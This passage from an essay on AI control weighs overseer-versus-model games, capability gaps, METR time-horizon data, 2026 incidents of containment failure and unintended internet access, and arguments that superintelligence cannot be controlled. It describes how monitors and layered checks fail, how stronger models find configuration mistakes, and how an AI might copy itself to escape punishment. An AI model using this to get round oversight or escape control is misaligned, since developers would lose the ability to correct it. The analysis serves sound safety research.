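Suppose the gap is 800 points and the overseer has a head start of 400. The overseer has a 9% chance of succeeding in a single leap. In four steps of 200 points, it has a 76% chance at each step, or 33% overall. Without the head start, the chance is 1% for a single leap and only 0.3% for four steps. Small steps therefore cannot replace a favourable setting. They also require someone to verify at each step that the stronger model can now be trusted, which AI control was supposed to make unnecessary.

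Even a 33% chance would be terrible odds for something that may be irreversible. Engels and colleagues contrast their results with American nuclear regulation, which aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. They also suggest thinking of control as having a half-life. If developers face a 10% chance of permanent failure every six months, they are more likely than not to have failed after about three years and four months. If they face the same risk only every two years, they reach that point after about 13 years. Slowing down therefore helps even if each step remains just as risky, and it would help more if developers used the time to reduce the 10% risk.

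#### What the games leave out

The measured decline could make AI control look harder than it is, because real overseers can learn from their mistakes and redesign a game that they keep losing. Also, no humans played as overseers, and they might notice things that a weak model misses.

The study could be too optimistic in other ways. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to play the hostile part, rather than models with hostile goals of their own. The hidden flaws were often obvious to a human reader. The study also does not consider that two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the war game, models described an escape but did not carry it out, so the results are little evidence of how a real attempt would go.

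Three of the four games have a single overseer, and in Mafia five play together, whereas a careful developer would use several separate checks. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 0.1%. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the checks would stay independent. He considers institutions such as central banks, whose decisions most citizens can't follow in detail. Legislators can still monitor the bank, courts can review it, and an elected government can change its mandate, because the bank's experts know only somewhat more than the people checking them.

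Rost then imagines a superintelligence with limited authority over people. Holding it to account, contesting its decisions and correcting it all require somebody who can understand what it is doing. If nobody can, these checks begin to weaken together. A company's reviewers, outside auditors and regulator could likewise become less effective together if none of them can follow the model's work any longer. In the worst case, three checks that each miss 10% of problems would all miss the same 10%, and that share would be rising. A limit on the model's computing power would not weaken in this way because it works even if nobody understands the model, but somebody still has to choose the right limit.

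### Where models stood in 2026

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the model that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had been happy to trust as a monitor. By May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times GPT-4's.

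This gives an idea of how quickly a capability gap can open if the trusted model stays the same while other models improve. It doesn't measure the gap directly, because a time horizon doesn't show how well a model can deceive a monitor, and developers may by now trust a better model than GPT-4.

METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks could therefore show that Mythos Preview was at least that capable, but they could not set the upper limit on a model's ability that the case for AI control needs. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but somebody then has to spend days or weeks on each to establish how long it takes a person. A model whose horizon doubles every few months would also soon exceed the range of the longer tasks.

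OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This and the lack of an upper limit suggest that in 2026 developers were losing information about their models faster than they were demonstrably losing control of them.

Whether the incidents of that year show that control had already failed depends on what went wrong. A safeguard may be missing or wrongly set up, or it may work as its designers intended and still fail to stop the model. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026), an opinion piece, attributes July's incidents to what appear to have been failures of configuration and containment. The unintended internet access in September also involved flaws that OpenAI could repair. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that models can now overcome safeguards that are properly set up.

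Careless mistakes become more dangerous as models improve. Suppose a company's systems contain ten mistakes, and a weak model has a 1% chance of noticing and using each one. The chance that it uses at least one is about 10%. If a stronger model has a 50% chance with each mistake, it will almost certainly use at least one. To bring the risk back down to 10%, the company would need to make about fifty times fewer mistakes. A developer can therefore lose control even if the model never defeats a safeguard that is working as designed, because its staff keep making mistakes at the usual human rate.

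Blaming an incident on a configuration mistake is only partly reassuring. The company can fix that mistake, but the incident shows that the model finds mistakes that earlier models did not.

### Is a superintelligence uncontrollable in principle?

Bostrom thought capability control could only be temporary. Several authors go further and argue that no method could control a superintelligence. Their arguments matter here mainly if they also apply to the weaker models that AI control is meant for.

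#### Safety without any risk

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. He complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even though computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before investing in it. The best he hopes for is "safer AI", which he considers inadequate because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake.

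It is not entirely clear what full control would be. One of Yampolskiy's examples is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car stops instantly in the fast lane of a motorway, it follows the order exactly but may kill the passenger. If it waits until it can pull over, it uses its own judgement about what the passenger wanted. Yampolskiy accepts that exact obedience is not desirable.

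The lack of a proof that the control problem can be solved is also only weak evidence that it can't be. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute such a claim.

His argument against partial safety is stronger. If people have to control a superintelligence forever, even a small yearly risk will eventually lead to failure, but only if that risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%, so people would probably stay safe forever even though control was never perfect.

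Yampolskiy deliberately studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also handle the easier ones. This is a sensible way to look for a solution, but even if such a superintelligence can't be controlled, less capable systems might still be. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases for later work, and says that a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Language models lie somewhere between that program and his superintelligence, and his argument doesn't establish how capable a system can be before it becomes uncontrollable.

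Yampolskiy accepts that work on easier cases could supply useful tools, but he says progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case. If so, controlling weaker models is useful only as preparation, or to gain time while people decide not to build the strongest ones.

#### A perfect safety checker

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) bases its argument on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever.

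Suppose a safety checker could examine any program and always correctly determine whether running it would harm people. According to the argument, this checker could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

1. Take any harmless program P.
2. Write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if P finishes, and causes none if P runs forever.
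4. By checking the new program for harm, the perfect checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes.
5. No program can do that for every P, so there is no perfect checker.

The reasoning is correct, but it applies to a checker that must be right about every possible program. A developer only needs to know about its own program. The developer can also accept a checker that sometimes returns "I don't know" and refuse to run the program in those cases, or it can stop every program after an hour. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether P finishes within an hour, since they can run P and wait.

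These workarounds have drawbacks. A cautious checker would probably return "I don't know" for anything as complicated as a large language model. Even a model that runs for only an hour can do a lot of harm. Programmers would also have to define "harm" precisely, which may be harder than anything in the proof.

The theorem applies to payroll software as much as to intelligent systems, and companies control payroll software well enough without a perfect checker. So the argument applies to the models that AI control is for, but it rules out only a method that gives the right answer about every program, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris never hoped for such a method.

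#### An argument from definitions

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible because of what the words mean. If he is right, there is no possible world in which people control one, and no experiment is needed to show it. His argument has ten steps, which can be reduced to four.

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
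2. If humans control a superintelligence, at least one human can limit what it does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So at least one human is as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Rudnick knows that less intelligent things sometimes control more intelligent ones. A parasitic fungus can make an infected ant climb a plant and bite onto a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. He therefore limits the premise to superintelligences, which rules out ants as counterexamples.

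The narrower premise needs a reason why superintelligences differ from ants in this respect. Being more intelligent than whatever limits them can't be the whole reason, because ants are also more intelligent than the fungus that controls them.

Rudnick's conclusion covers every possible world, so counterexamples are also easy to find. The child who moves first in the counting game limits a superintelligence, because it cannot win under the rules. Someone who unplugs a superintelligent machine a second after it starts also limits it. Rudnick could correctly reply that neither example shows people controlling the machine in whatever way they want. But his premise covers any limit at all, and a premise about complete control would need a different defence.

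He also reports a more practical reason for pessimism, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People keep contracts partly because they can be punished for breaking them, but an advanced AI could keep copies of itself in many places, so people would have no way to imprison or kill it. Even a fairly ordinary model might manage to copy itself if nobody prevented it, so preventing this seems an obvious task for AI control. The argument from definitions doesn't cover such a model, because it applies only to superintelligences.

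### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, relies less on logic and more on how organisations behave. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, holds that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they meet five requirements. They must be able to

- understand the system,
- change its goals,
- set boundaries to its behaviour,
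- override its decisions,
- shut it down in an emergency.

He argues that people could not realistically do all this with a superintelligence, because they would be competing with something faster and better at strategy. Even if it were perfectly aligned, its thinking would be too fast and complicated for them to have much meaningful control. Companies are also building AI in a race that rewards them for handing decisions over to it.

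To illustrate the problem of speed, Aguirre imagines a human chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than he does. While he sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the office. If he takes ten minutes over a decision, his staff wait more than eight hours. A year of the company's business takes about a week of his time.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff would then find bureaucratic ways around the chief executive. They mean well, but they can't run a company that spends most of its time waiting. They would gradually take over his authority until the company could act at its own speed. Clark finds the analogy quite persuasive.

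The staff would do it because consulting the chief executive slows the company down. Suppose the company makes its decisions one after another, and each takes an hour, or 50 hours if it goes to the chief executive. If he decides only 2% of cases, the average rises to 1.98 hours, so the company works at about half its possible speed. If he decides 10%, the average is 5.9 hours, and a rival that never consults its chief executive would be almost six times as fast.

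The staff in this example need not be more intelligent than the chief executive. A model no more intelligent than a person would create the same difficulty if it ran fifty times as fast, or if thousands of copies worked at once. This part of Aguirre's argument therefore applies to the bounded systems that Greenblatt and Shlegeris want to control.

Aguirre's example doesn't show that control is impossible, however. The chief executive could order the company to stop work whenever he goes to bed. If the staff obeyed, he would keep his authority but lose most of the company's speed. A developer can likewise make a model wait for approval, without the expense of paying idle staff. The obstacle is that rivals may not wait, so the example is strongest as an argument about competition. A rule that made every company wait would weaken it considerably.

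The claim that people would lose any contest with a superintelligence is harder to assess. People would win the counting game, but the real world has no complete list of permitted moves, so a superintelligence might do something nobody had thought to forbid. With weaker models, the outcome depends on the size of the capability gap and on how well the developer has chosen the setting, so Aguirre's conclusion about superintelligence does not automatically apply to them.

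AI control also requires less than Aguirre does. It relies mostly on boundaries, overrides and shutdown. Developers don't have to understand a model's reasoning completely or be able to change its goals, as long as they can stop it from doing serious harm. The insurance company's directors had roughly this sort of control through their checkpoint, although they could no longer give their agent a new purpose. A model could therefore be under control in the 2023 sense without being under meaningful control in Aguirre's sense.

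The capability gap still matters for these weaker requirements. A shutdown switch can work without anybody understanding the model, but people have to know when to use it. Similarly, an override is of little use to people who can't tell good decisions from bad ones. As the gap grows, people may lose the ability to judge when to intervene some time before they lose the power to do it.

Aguirre thinks some advanced AI can be controlled. In an earlier essay, summarised in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, he recommends building AI tools that can be extremely capable without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The agents that companies were trying to control in 2026 were general, and companies wanted them to work alone for long periods, so every increase in their intelligence brought them nearer to the combination he wants to prohibit.

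He also allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually, with extreme care, and used formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system has a certain property. He thinks this approach would require developers to reverse nearly all their current priorities and practices.

Formal proofs are attractive here because they make the capability gap matter less. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a small, simple program can check every step of it. An untrusted model could therefore find the proof, and a trusted checker would catch any invalid step, however capable the model was. But the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong property, so people would still have to write down exactly what they wanted the model to prove. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a property such as "this system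 will not harm people".
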